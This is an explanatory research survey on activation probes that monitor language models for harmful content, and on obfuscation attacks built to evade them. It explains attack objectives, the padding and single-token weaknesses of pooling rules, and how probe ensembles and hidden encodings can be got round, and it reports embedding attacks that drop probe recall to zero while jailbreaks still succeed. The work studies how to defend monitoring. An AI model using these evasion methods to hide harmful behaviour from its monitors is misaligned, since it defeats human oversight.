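# Which Activation Probe Architectures Resist Obfuscation Attacks

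## What an activation probe is and what an obfuscation attack tries to do

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state while the model processes text. It returns a score for some concept, such as harmfulness, deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. Probes are appealing largely because they need little extra compute, since the model computes its internal state anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they use about a million times less compute than monitoring with a second language model. Google DeepMind already runs misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

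Probes might also improve security, because a model's internal state causes its output and monitoring that state might catch harmful behavior at its source, however the user words the request. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker tries to make the model behave harmfully while the probe still scores its internal state as harmless.

The question of which probes resist such attacks dates to December 2024, when Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, attacked a wide range of monitors and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. In the abstract of the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) call their results "nuanced". They still conclude that these monitors are not robust, but they add that some probe architectures resist attacks better than others, and they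 suggest designs that reduce the weakness without fixing it.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds an update computed from the vector itself and the vectors of earlier tokens. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. Llama-3.3-70B, which McKenzie and colleagues probed, has 80 layers, so a conversation of 500 tokens produces 40,000 activations, and a probe designer has to decide which of them to read.

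The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a question holds a good deal of information about the whole question, but not all of it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes this information as compressed and filtered by the time it reaches a later position, which is the usual argument for reading activations at many positions and combining them.

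### How a defender trains a probe

The defender gathers texts with labels (harmful or benign), runs them through the model, stores the activations from a chosen layer and fits a classifier to them. The model's own weights stay as they were. The simplest classifier is linear:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the score. The dot product w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The vector w defines a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it. A sigmoid then squeezes the score to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The defender then sets a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. Kramár and colleagues follow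 this procedure with activations from a layer in the middle of the model.

Some linear probes need no such fitting. A mean-difference probe uses the average harmful activation minus the average benign activation as w.

An attacker can exploit this formula by shifting h by a vector δ for which w · δ = 0, which leaves the score unchanged however large the shift. An activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a single linear probe constrains only one direction, so many such shifts exist.

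A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe with one hidden layer computes several linear scores first and then combines them:

score = v · ReLU(W h + c) + b

Each row of the matrix W computes a linear score, c shifts the scores, ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and v combines the results in a weighted sum. This allows the decision boundary to bend. Suppose harmful activations form two clusters on opposite sides of the benign cluster. No flat boundary separates both harmful clusters from the benign one, but an MLP probe with two hidden units, one for each harmful cluster, can. Training is less predictable, however. Kramár and colleagues found high variance between probes that differed only in their random starting point, particularly among nonlinear ones.

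### The defender's choices

The choice of which tokens a probe reads may matter as much as the type of classifier. Bailey and colleagues distinguish input-based probes, which read only the last token of the prompt, from generation-based probes, which read the tokens of the model's answer. An input-based probe can raise a flag before the model starts to answer. A generation-based probe has to wait for the answer, but the attacker then has to keep the probe's score low over more text.

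A probe that reads more than one token needs a pooling rule to turn many values into one score. A mean-pooled probe averages over tokens, a max-pooled probe takes the highest token score, and an attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for accuracy on ordinary text, including one that takes the highest average over any short window of neighbouring tokens. Kramár and colleagues were also concerned with accuracy on ordinary text, and moved towards maximum-based rules because a short harmful passage can have little effect on the average over a very long prompt. Accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show whether a rule will resist an adversary.

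Probes also differ in which layers they read and how they combine them. McKenzie and colleagues read a single layer, the 31st of 80, which they picked by comparing candidates on held-out data. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reads all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with their activations joined end to end into one long vector. Bailey and colleagues mostly score each layer separately and average the scores. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a probe that learns weights over every combination of layer and token position.

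A defender can also train several probes and combine them. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages three attention probes trained from different random starting points. Another kind of monitor, the outlier detector, flags activations that look unusual. The defender fits it only to normal activations, so it needs no examples of harm.

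After an attack, the defender may leave the probe fixed or retrain it on activations from earlier attacks (adversarial retraining). Bailey and colleagues introduced Obfuscated Adversarial Training (OAT), which freezes the probe and retrains the model so that its harmful activations stay detectable.

All these options can be combined freely, so two probes called "linear" can differ in tokens, layers and pooling. A defender can learn little about any one choice from comparing them unless the experimenters held the others constant.

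### The attacker's two goals

Bailey and colleagues call an activation obfuscated when the monitor gives it a low score although the concept that the monitor should detect is clearly present. To produce one deliberately, the attacker solves a joint problem:

minimise L_beh(M(x)) + λ · L_obf(R(x))

Here x is the attacker's input, M(x) is the model's output, and R(x) denotes the activations that x produces. The behaviour loss L_beh is small when the model does what the attacker wants, such as starting to write a harmful answer. The obfuscation loss L_obf is small when the activations look harmless, and it is often just the probe's score. The parameter λ ≥ 0 sets the relative weight of the two losses.

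The attacker needs both terms. If λ is zero, the attack is an ordinary jailbreak, which gets the model past its refusals but does not control the probe's score. If λ is very large, the attacker can settle on an easy but useless solution, an input that makes the model refuse or discuss something harmless. The probe then correctly detects nothing harmful, so the attack has not fooled it.

Whether evading the probe conflicts with keeping the harmful behaviour is an empirical question, and most of the disagreement about probes is over the answer. Bailey and colleagues describe two possibilities. If harmful behaviour required activations to point along one "harmfulness direction", a linear probe on that direction would be impossible to evade without also disabling the behaviour. If many different regions of activation space lead to the same harmful output, a probe trained on some of those regions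 will miss the others. In an intermediate case, an attacker might evade the probe but keep the behaviour only in a degraded form, a loss of performance that the 2026 abstract calls an obfuscation tax.

### Counting what gets through

Each goal needs its own measurement. For detection, most of the studies use recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmful cases the probe catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of benign cases.

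Suppose a probe scores 1,000 benign and 100 harmful cases. For a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the defender sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest benign score, so ten benign cases trigger an alarm. If 92 of the harmful cases score above that threshold, recall at 1% FPR is 92%. If an attacker then modifies the 100 harmful requests and only 3 still score above the same threshold, recall falls to 3%.

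If a probe flags only three of 100 modified requests, its recall is 3%, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful answers escaped. If the model gave harmful answers to 90 of the requests (a jailbreak rate of 90%), at least 87 got past the probe. If the modifications confused the model so badly that it gave only 4 harmful answers, at most 4 did. A study therefore has to report the jailbreak rate beside recall or measure evasion differently. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) measures evasion only among harmful responses. In the first case, if all three flagged responses were harmful, that gives 87 out of 90, or about 97%.

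The threshold is strict because there is so much benign traffic. Even at 1% FPR, a service with a million benign requests a day raises 10,000 false alarms. A probe can perform poorly at a strict threshold even when nobody has attacked it. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC (the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one) above 0.95 on their development data, but at 1% FPR it caught only 43% of high-stakes interactions. A drop from 43% to zero is a smaller effect than a drop from 100% to zero, so comparisons also need the detection rate before the attack.

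The measure is also sensitive to sampling. In the worked example, the threshold depends on the ten highest-scoring benign texts, so a slightly different sample could move it considerably. Bailey and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their data, and in a few cases they found much higher recall at 2% FPR than at 1%.

### What the attacker can see and change

A probe that resists one attacker may be helpless against another. The attackers in these studies run, roughly, from most access to least:

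| Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the model's training | The whole model, but not the probe that the defender trains afterwards | The model's weights |
| Embedding attack | Weights and gradients of model and probe | The continuous vectors fed to the model |
| Token attack with gradients | Weights and gradients of model and probe | Text that someone could type |
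| Token attack with scores only | The model's output probabilities and the probe's score | Text that someone could type |
| Black-box prompting | The model's reply, and at most whether the monitor blocked it | Text that someone could type |

An attacker with gradients can compute which small change would lower the loss fastest, while an attacker without them has to try candidates and keep the better ones. Both white-box rows allow gradients, but the embedding attack is less realistic. It can use any sequence of vectors, including the majority that correspond to no text, so it searches a larger space that includes every token attack. It is a good test of the worst case but a poor predictor of what a customer could do in a chat window, because a hosted service accepts only text.

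*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) includes an attack of the third kind, a gradient-guided text search that tries to elicit unsafe behaviour and evade the detector at the same time. The text attacks of Bailey and colleagues are of the fourth kind because they used scores but no gradients.

The top row does not fit the ranking neatly. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the attacker first fine-tunes the model, and the defender then trains a new monitor on the fine-tuned model. The attacker has great control over the activations but must guess what kind of probe the defender will use.

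An attacker may know how a defence works without having access to it. Aremu and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it using the output of some version of the monitor, even a home-made copy. They point out that when a monitor is deterministic and public, the copy is exact, so any attack that evades the copy also evades the deployed monitor. Keeping a probe's weights private helps only to the extent that outsiders cannot build a close substitute.

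### Why a failed attack settles little

A successful obfuscation attack proves that the probe has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that it has none, because any search can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token additions to a text.

Whether a probe looks robust to typed text can depend heavily on the search method used to attack it. Bailey and colleagues found no successful obfuscation with one standard method for finding adversarial text, but succeeded with a modified version of another, which they ran for a long time. They suspect the second method worked because it could add and delete tokens as well as swap them.

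*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which draws on earlier work on image classifiers, warns that existing attacks may fail on a new defence only because they were tuned to older ones. It also describes gradient masking, in which a defence distorts the gradients so that a gradient-based search stalls even though the weakness remains. This could happen with a max-pooled probe. A strict maximum passes gradient through only the highest-scoring token at each step, which could slow an attack without removing the activations that would defeat the probe.

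The accepted way to test a defence is with an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as one built after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of it. If the defender changes the defence, the test starts again. Passing the test does not guarantee that a defence is robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) similarly broke twelve defences for language models, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

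A claim that a probe "resists" attack should state what access the attacker had and how much effort they spent. Resistance can mean that a serious search found no successful attack, or that it found one but took far longer. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure in the way that cryptography is if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. A defender who only wants to deter casual misuse may reasonably accept less.

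## What the mathematics of pooling and ensembling predicts

A defender can derive some of a probe's weaknesses from its formula before anyone runs an attack. The formula shows which attacks a pooling rule excludes and which it makes easy, and experimenters can test these predictions. It can't show that a probe is safe, because it leaves out how the model reacts to the attacker's input.

### Five ways to pool

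Suppose a probe has given a score s_j to each token j of a text with n tokens. The two simplest pooling rules are:

mean: S = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

max: S = the largest of s_1, s_2, …, s_n

If the harmful evidence sits in a few tokens, mean pooling dilutes their scores with those of all the other tokens, while max pooling uses only the highest score.

An attention probe computes two numbers for each token instead of one:

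attention: S = a_1 (v · y_1) + … + a_n (v · y_n)

where a_j = e^(q · y_j) / (e^(q · y_1) + … + e^(q · y_n))

Here y_j is the activation at token j or, in the version that Kramár and colleagues use, the output of a small MLP applied to that activation. Training sets the vectors q and v. The token's attention logit, q · y_j, determines its weight a_j, and v · y_j is the value that the token contributes. The weights are positive and add up to one, so S is a weighted average of the values. A few harmful tokens with high logits can dominate the score of a long text.

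A head is one pair of q and v, and a probe with several heads adds up their outputs. Code published by the research group EleutherAI starts training such probes with q at zero, so every token initially has the same weight, apart from a learned adjustment for position, and the probe is a mean-pooled one. In EleutherAI's tests on ordinary classification tasks, probes with eight heads mostly beat mean-pooled probes, while single-head probes had mixed results.

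Kramár and colleagues found that softmax weighting, the exponential formula for a_j, caused too many false alarms on long texts. Their MultiMax probe drops the weights and takes the highest value separately for each of its H heads:

MultiMax: S = max_j (v_1 · y_j) + … + max_j (v_H · y_j)

With one head, this is ordinary max pooling of the values. With several, each head can pick out a different token, so different passages can supply different kinds of evidence. Kramár and colleagues always use the hard maximum when running the probe, but not always when training it.

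The last rule is the windowed one from McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, here with windows of w tokens:

max of rolling means: S = the largest value, over all positions t, of (s_(t−w+1) + … + s_t) / w

A run of harmful tokens still scores high after this averaging, while an isolated spike mostly does not. Kramár and colleagues combine the rule with attention by taking an attention-weighted average inside each window, by default with ten heads and windows of ten tokens. The tests without gradient access measure how well MultiMax and the windowed probes do in practice.

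### A worked example

If 5 tokens in a 100-token answer score +6 and the other 95 score −2, the mean is (5 × 6 − 95 × 2) / 100 = −1.6, and the max is 6. If attention pooling uses each token's score as both its value and its logit, the token's weight is proportional to e^score. A token at +6 then has about 3,000 times the weight of a token at −2, and the pooled score is about 5.95.

Now suppose that text is added to the end of the answer and doesn't change the first 100 scores. The table shows the result of adding 100 tokens with a score of −2 each and, separately, of adding one token with a value of −3 and an attention logit of 10.

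| Pooling rule | Original answer | 100 tokens at −2 added | One token added (value −3, logit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.6 | −1.8 | −1.61 |
| Max (or MultiMax with one head) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Attention, one head | 5.95 | 5.90 | −2.24 |
| Max of rolling means, w = 10, harmful tokens in a row | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Max of rolling means, w = 10, harmful tokens far apart | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The mean in the first column may still be enough to detect the harmful text, because a defender would set the threshold from data. A wholly benign text of this kind would score −2, so the harmful tokens raise the mean by 0.4. In a text of n tokens, they raise it by 40/n, which is 0.2 for 200 tokens and 0.004 for 10,000. In a long enough text, this difference is lost in the ordinary variation between benign texts, even if the attacker does nothing to hide the harmful tokens.

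Attention handles plain padding well but handles the single odd token very badly. That token's weight is proportional to e^10, or about 22,000, against about 2,000 for the five harmful tokens together, so it dominates the average and its value of −3 pulls the pooled score down. This weakness arises because the logit and the value use separate vectors. If they used the same vector, a token could attract attention only by scoring high, and one added token could lower the pooled score here by at most about 0.07. Pushing the score below zero would then take about 33,000 added tokens. Separate vectors give the probe more flexibility on ordinary text, but training only fits the probe to tokens that occur in the training data, and nothing in the formula limits the logit of other tokens.

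In the attention-weighted rolling probe, a token with a high logit and a low value affects only the windows that contain it, so the maximum comes from another window. An attacker would have to lower the score of every window that overlaps the harmful passage. The plain rolling mean is instead vulnerable to text inserted between the harmful tokens. When five harmful tokens are in a row, the highest window average is 2, but it falls to −1.2 if they are so far apart that no window contains two of them.

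The max never falls in this table because adding numbers to a set can't lower its largest value. This also holds for benign texts, where every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose benign tokens exceed the threshold independently, and the defender has set the threshold so that 1% of benign 100-token texts trigger an alarm. Then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of benign 10,000-token texts will trigger one. Real token scores are not independent, so the true figure should be lower. But if the defender raises the threshold to limit false alarms on long texts, a peak of 6 may no longer exceed it.

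### The monotonicity argument, and its test on malware

Malware analysts have faced the padding problem for two decades. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tests the same remedy on detectors that represent an Android app as a set of features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Attackers get past these detectors by adding harmless code whose features outweigh the malicious ones. They commonly only add code, because removing code could break the malware.

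The proposed detector encodes each feature separately as a vector and takes the highest value in each coordinate over all features. Call the resulting vector r(S) for an app S. If an attacker adds code o, then

r(S ∪ o) ≥ r(S) in every coordinate

A final classifier, the head, turns r into a score. If the head is monotone, meaning that its output never falls when a coordinate of r rises, the padded app scores at least as high as the original. A linear head is monotone if none of its weights are negative.

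The condition on the head matters because the head can cancel malicious evidence even when the pooling step has preserved all of it. If r has two coordinates and the head subtracts the second from the first, an app with r = (3, 0) scores 3. Adding a feature with the vector (0, 5) changes r to (3, 5), which lowers the score to −2.

Herzog and colleagues attacked their detectors in five ways. Their strongest attacker has white-box access and adds up to 100 pieces of benign code, each time choosing the piece that lowers the score most. With an ordinary head, this attacker succeeded on 99.9% of the malware the detector had caught under sum pooling and 99.5% under max pooling. Max pooling reduced the success rate of an attacker who adds code blindly from 66% to 49%, but one attack that queries the detector for scores did better against max pooling than against sum pooling, with results that varied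 widely between training runs. With max pooling and a monotone head, none of the five attacks succeeded. Sum pooling with non-negative feature values and a monotone head held up just as well, so the protection comes from monotonicity, and max pooling is only a convenient way to get it.

The monotone head lowered F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 48.1 to 38.4, because a monotone detector can't use any feature as evidence that an input is benign.

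The order of operations therefore matters for activation probes. A probe that scores each token and then takes the highest score satisfies the monotonicity condition, since nothing happens after the maximum. MultiMax satisfies it too, because it adds up its heads' maxima. A probe that first takes the maximum of each coordinate of the activations and then applies a linear classifier does not, because some of its weights will usually be negative. All three could reasonably be called "max-pooled". With mean pooling and a linear probe, the order makes no difference.

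As with the malware detector, harmless content can't lower the score here. A long, harmless report that quotes one dangerous paragraph scores at least as high as that paragraph's tokens. Quoting the paragraph can reduce its score only if the model represents a quoted instruction differently from a real one.

### Where the guarantee stops in a transformer

The malware proof requires the detector to encode each feature independently of the others, but a transformer computes each activation partly from the tokens before it. Text added before a passage can therefore change all of the passage's activations. For a language model, the guarantee for max pooling covers only appended text, which leaves those activations unchanged.

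How much this guarantee helps depends on what the probe reads. If a max-pooled probe reads every token of the prompt, no suffix can lower the score below what the harmful request reached alone. This is useful because adding a suffix to a harmful request is a common attack. The limit doesn't apply to prefixes. If the probe reads the model's answer, all of the attacker's text comes earlier and may influence every activation the probe reads. The guarantee then means only that text the model writes after the harmful part can't lower the score. It doesn't protect input-based probes, because they read a single activation, which any earlier text can alter.

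In one of the malware experiments, Herzog and colleagues made only the last step of an ordinary neural network monotone, by removing the negative weights from its output layer. The white-box attacker still succeeded every time, because the added features lowered the values that the unconstrained layers below passed to the output layer. A max-pooled probe on a transformer resembles that network more than it resembles the detector that resisted the attack.

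The attacker can also reword the harmful request instead of adding to it. Herzog and colleagues exclude the corresponding case, removing malicious features, from their threat model. An embedding attack can lower the high scores directly. In the worked example, it has to lower the scores of all five tokens at +6, because the probe will detect any token the attack misses.

Against an attacker who can change the token scores themselves, max pooling offers no guarantee, but it makes the attacker meet more conditions than mean pooling does. To evade a mean-pooled probe, the attacker only has to make the sum of the scores low enough, which a few extremely low scores can do. To evade a max-pooled probe on a 500-token answer, the attacker has to keep all 500 scores below the threshold. Most tokens score low anyway, though, and a single change to the prompt may lower many scores together.

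### Many small changes

Everything so far concerns text that an attacker adds. Mean pooling looks better when the input instead undergoes small changes spread over its whole length. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on how far a transformer's pooled output can move when its input changes slightly. The bounds for different pooling rules differ only by a factor. With n tokens and d dimensions, this factor is 1/√n for the mean, 1 for a single designated token, √n for the sum and √min(n, d) for the maximum of each coordinate. For 100 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.1 for the mean and 10 for the maximum.

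This does not make mean-pooled probes a hundred times harder to attack, because these are ceilings and the actual movement may be far smaller. More importantly, averaging shrinks the harmful signal along with the noise. In the earlier example of the 100-token answer, assume that the attacker can shift each token's score separately, which is unrealistic, and that effort is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. To bring the mean down to the benign level of −2, the attacker must lower every score by 0.4, an effort of 4. To bring the max down to −2, the attacker must lower five scores by 8 each, an effort of about 18.

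If m of the n tokens are harmful, an attacker needs √(n/m) times as much effort to evade max pooling as to evade mean pooling. The advantage of max pooling is large when only a few of the tokens are harmful and disappears when all of them are. It may be small for an answer that consists of harmful instructions from start to finish.

Ennadir and colleagues also ran attacks. They used image classifiers built on a transformer, on two standard sets of small pictures (CIFAR-10, with ten classes, and CIFAR-100, with a hundred), and changed every pixel slightly in a single step along the gradient. Their success rates, in per cent, were:

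| Pooling rule | CIFAR-10, small change | CIFAR-10, larger change | CIFAR-100, small change | CIFAR-100, larger change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single designated token | 18.6 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 44.0 |
| Mean | 18.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 | 41.4 |
| Max | 20.3 | 26.0 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| Attention | 13.9 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 32.9 |
| Sum | 10.9 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

The small change is 3/255 of a pixel's range. The paper gives the other change as both 8/255 and 2/255, but 8/255 appears to be correct because that change has higher success rates.

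Max and mean pooling perform about equally, and which does better depends on the column. Sum pooling, which is tied for the worst factor in the theory, looks the most robust by a wide margin. This is hard to believe because the attack's success rate does not change when the attacker may make larger changes, which is a typical symptom of gradient masking. A single-step attack can't distinguish gradient masking from real robustness, and an attack with many steps might change the whole ranking.

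Little of this evidence applies to activation probes. The pixel attack resembles a weak embedding attack, not an attack that adds text. It also only has to produce a wrong label, whereas an obfuscation attack must also preserve the harmful behaviour. The evidence supports little beyond the claims that pooling can affect robustness and that max pooling has no general advantage once the attacker can alter every part of the input.

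### How many probes would fill the space?

If one linear probe constrains one direction, it is tempting to add probes until the attacker has nowhere left to go. Take a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, a common size, and 70 linear probes, as many as a defender would collect over 70 rounds of retraining. Fixing the scores of all 70 gives 70 linear equations:

w_1 · h = c_1, …, w_70 · h = c_70

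If the 70 weight vectors are linearly independent, the attacker can choose any 70 scores, and the activations that produce them form a flat space with 4,096 − 70 = 4,026 dimensions. The actual constraint is weaker, because each score only needs to be below its threshold, not at an exact value. By this count, a defender would need thousands of probes to leave the attacker with few directions in which to move.

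The number of probes does affect how far the activation has to move. Let each weight vector have length one, let every pair have the dot product ρ (a measure of how similar the probes are), and suppose the attacker has to lower all m scores by Δ. The shortest shift that does so has the length

Δ × √( m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

For 70 probes at right angles to one another, ρ is zero and the shift is 8.4 times as long as for a single probe. For ρ = 0.5, it is only 1.4 times as long, and adding more probes can't raise that past 1.42. Probes that a defender trains on similar data for the same concept may well be similar, in which case most of them lengthen the shift very little.

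The attacker is limited mainly by which shifts in the activations leave the harmful behaviour intact. Suppose that the behaviour depends on certain directions in activation space and survives any shift perpendicular to them. If a probe's weight vector w lies entirely within those directions, the attacker can't lower the score without disturbing the behaviour, and the other 4,095 dimensions don't help. If w makes an angle θ with them, the attacker can shift the activations along the perpendicular component of w, but the shift must be 1/sin θ times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. At 90 degrees the two are the same length, and at 10 degrees the restricted shift is nearly six times as long. A shift that large may break the behaviour anyway, because the model's later layers respond to it in ways that this linear picture ignores.

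The attacker also controls the activations only through the input, so many points in those 4,026 dimensions may not correspond to any input, especially if the input must be text that someone could type. Probes on several layers can't simply count as further independent conditions, because each layer's activations are computed from those of the layer before.

### Averaging or flagging on any one

A defender with several probes can average their scores or flag a text when any one of them exceeds its threshold. Averaging the scores of linear probes that read the same activation is equivalent to using a single linear probe whose weight vector is the average of the individual probes' weight vectors, so 70 averaged probes constrain the activation along one direction instead of 70.

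This doesn't shorten the shift. In the symmetric case above, the shortest way to lower the average by Δ is to lower every score by Δ, so the formula gives the same length for both rules. The rules differ when the attacker can't lower some scores without spoiling the harmful answer. Suppose three probes each score 4, and the attacker can lower only the first. Lowering it to −14 brings the average to −2, but the other two probes still fire under the any-probe rule. Averaging therefore lets an attacker compensate for probes they can't fool by making another probe's score very low.

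Averaging after the sigmoid limits this trick, because no probe's score can then fall below zero. The three scores become roughly 0.98, 0.98 and 0, which average 0.65.

Like the max over tokens, the any-probe rule accumulates false alarms, because it takes a max over probes. If 70 probes each flag 1% of benign texts and their mistakes are independent, together they flag about 50%. To keep the total at 1%, the defender has to set each probe to flag about 0.014%, and at that stricter threshold each probe misses more harmful texts. Probes that make the same mistakes add fewer false alarms, but they also tend to miss the same harmful texts. A fair comparison between the two rules has to hold the overall false positive rate fixed.

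### A toy model of hidden information

All of this assumes that harmfulness leaves some linear trace. A small construction shows that a model could use a piece of information while ordinary linear probes find nothing. Let c be +1 if the model is about to behave harmfully and −1 if not. Let z be an unrelated quantity that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model stores two numbers in its activation:

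u = z and t = z × c

Harmful cases then give (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and benign cases give (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a mean-difference probe has zero weights. Training a linear probe on cross-entropy also ends at zero weights, because by symmetry no direction reduces the loss. An MLP probe with two hidden units can still separate the groups by computing ReLU(u + t) + ReLU(−u − t), which equals 2 in every harmful case and 0 in every benign one. The model's own next layer can compute the same expression, which is how the model would go on using c.

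The construction is fragile. A linear probe with weights (1, 1) would output ±2 for harmful cases and 0 for benign ones, so it could catch half the harmful cases with no false alarms, although normal training would not produce these weights. If a later layer writes c back into the residual stream in plain form, a linear probe on that layer can detect c. To prevent this, the model would have to hide c again at every layer the defender probes, or recover it only inside a layer and never write it to the residual stream.

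Arranging any of this also requires control of the model's weights. An attacker who only chooses inputs has to work with the encodings the model already has. For that attacker, the toy model shows at most that evading a linear probe and keeping the behaviour need not conflict.

### Predictions

If this reasoning is right, experiments should find the following.

- Harmless text after a harmful passage lowers the score of a mean-pooled probe steadily and leaves that of a max-pooled probe exactly where it was. Text before the passage can lower both.
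- Attention probes do well on ordinary text but are easier to defeat than max-pooled ones, because a single token can take over the weighting.
- Max pooling does not stop an embedding attack outright. If it helps, the attack needs more effort or spoils more of the harmful answer, and the benefit is greatest when the harm is confined to a few tokens.
- Seventy rounds of retraining a linear probe do not exhaust the attacker's options. If attacks start to fail, the harmful behaviour should be breaking down at the same time.
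- At the same overall false positive rate, flagging on any one probe beats averaging only if the probes differ from one another and the attacker can't fool all of them without damaging the behaviour.
- An attacker who controls the model's training can hide from linear probes on one layer more easily than from nonlinear probes or from probes on many layers.

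## Single attacks with full access against linear, nonlinear and outlier-based probes

An early paper, *Activation Monitoring* (2024), reported that probes resist adversarial pressure better than text classifiers do, whatever access the attacker has. But its abstract also describes existing text-based monitors as easy to break, so a probe could be more robust than they are and still fail against an attacker who optimises against it directly.

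Bailey and colleagues tried such direct attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. In their harmfulness experiments, they attacked one monitor at a time, then checked whether the same attack fooled the others.

### The data and the monitors

The benign questions came from UltraChat, a large collection of chat dialogues, and from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. Llama wrote the answers to these questions, but the harmful requests and their answers came from an existing dataset. A generation-based probe could therefore have learned to recognise Llama's writing style instead of harm. The tests on ordinary jailbreaks below are evidence against this, because Llama wrote those harmful answers too and the probes still caught most of them.

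Bailey and colleagues compared three main classifiers. The first is a mean-difference probe, which scores an activation by its cosine similarity to the difference between the two class averages, so the activation's magnitude doesn't affect the score. The second is a linear probe trained by logistic regression, and the third is an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 64 units. They trained an input-based and a generation-based version of each.

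All of these probes read every layer. For an answer of n tokens and a model with L layers, the generation-based score is a double average:

S = (sum of the scores for all L layers and all n tokens) / (L × n)

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a probe that scores every answer token at every layer averages 6,400 scores for a 200-token answer, while an input-based probe averages only 32. In both cases, very low scores can offset high ones.

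To fit the outlier detector, the defender computes, for each layer, the mean μ of the benign activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how these variations are related. An activation h with d entries then gets the score

D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) / d

This is a squared distance from the benign mean that gives more weight to directions in which benign activations vary little. Suppose their variance is 9 in one direction and 0.09 in another, uncorrelated direction. Moving 3 units away from the mean adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second, before the division by d. Bailey and colleagues call this a Gaussian detector because it amounts to fitting a normal distribution to the benign activations. In the harmfulness experiments, it read only the last token of the prompt.

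They also built a detector from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct benign activations. An activation scores high if the network fits it poorly. They used the VAE only in their experiments with backdoored models, described below.

### Ordinary jailbreaks

Bailey and colleagues first tested the probes on seven types of jailbreak that nobody had optimised against a probe. They kept only the attempts that succeeded according to StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that rates how harmful and useful an answer is. The probes' training data contained no jailbreaks. The table shows recall (%) at 1% FPR for four of the types and the average over all seven.

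| Probe | Automated suffix search | Rewriting by another model | Several turns | Miscellaneous | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference, input-based | 16 | 0 | 33 | 29 | 40 |
| Logistic regression, input-based | 92 | 64 | 76 | 59 | 84 |
| Quadratic, input-based | 88 | 94 | 87 | 71 | 91 |
| MLP, input-based | 96 | 83 | 87 | 66 | 90 |
| Mean-difference, generation-based | 64 | 23 | 54 | 75 | 72 |
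| Logistic regression, generation-based | 96 | 95 | 90 | 88 | 95 |
| Quadratic, generation-based | 96 | 96 | 90 | 90 | 96 |
| MLP, generation-based | 97 | 97 | 91 | 90 | 96 |

The quadratic probe is a second nonlinear design. Its score can also depend on products of two entries of the activation. On the three jailbreak types not in the table, all the probes except the mean-difference ones had at least 99% recall. For the median jailbreak type, logistic regression and MLP probes had above 90% recall whether they read the prompt or the answer.

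The choice between a linear and a nonlinear classifier matters mostly for probes that read the end of the prompt. For these, the MLP probe beats logistic regression by six percentage points on average, and by 19 on requests that another model has rewritten. For generation-based probes, the average difference is less than one point. A likely reason is that the rewriting often disguises a request as creative writing, which changes the prompt a lot but leaves the answer about as harmful as before.

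The mean-difference probe is so weak on some of these jailbreaks that a defender would learn little from low recall under attack. The other probes generalised well to unfamiliar prompts, but this may not hold for every dataset. Bailey and colleagues cite Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), who found that probes trained to detect jailbreaks often missed types absent from the training data.

### Embedding attacks

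In the embedding attack, the attacker appends a short sequence of optimised vectors to the harmful request. The same vectors have to work for every request, and Bailey and colleagues trained them on one part of the harmful data and tested them on another.

The control attack used only the behaviour loss. It jailbroke the model, but the probes' recall generally stayed high. Adding the obfuscation loss often reduced recall from 100% to 0%, while the jailbreak rate stayed at about 90%. One such attack on a linear probe took about ten minutes on a single GPU.

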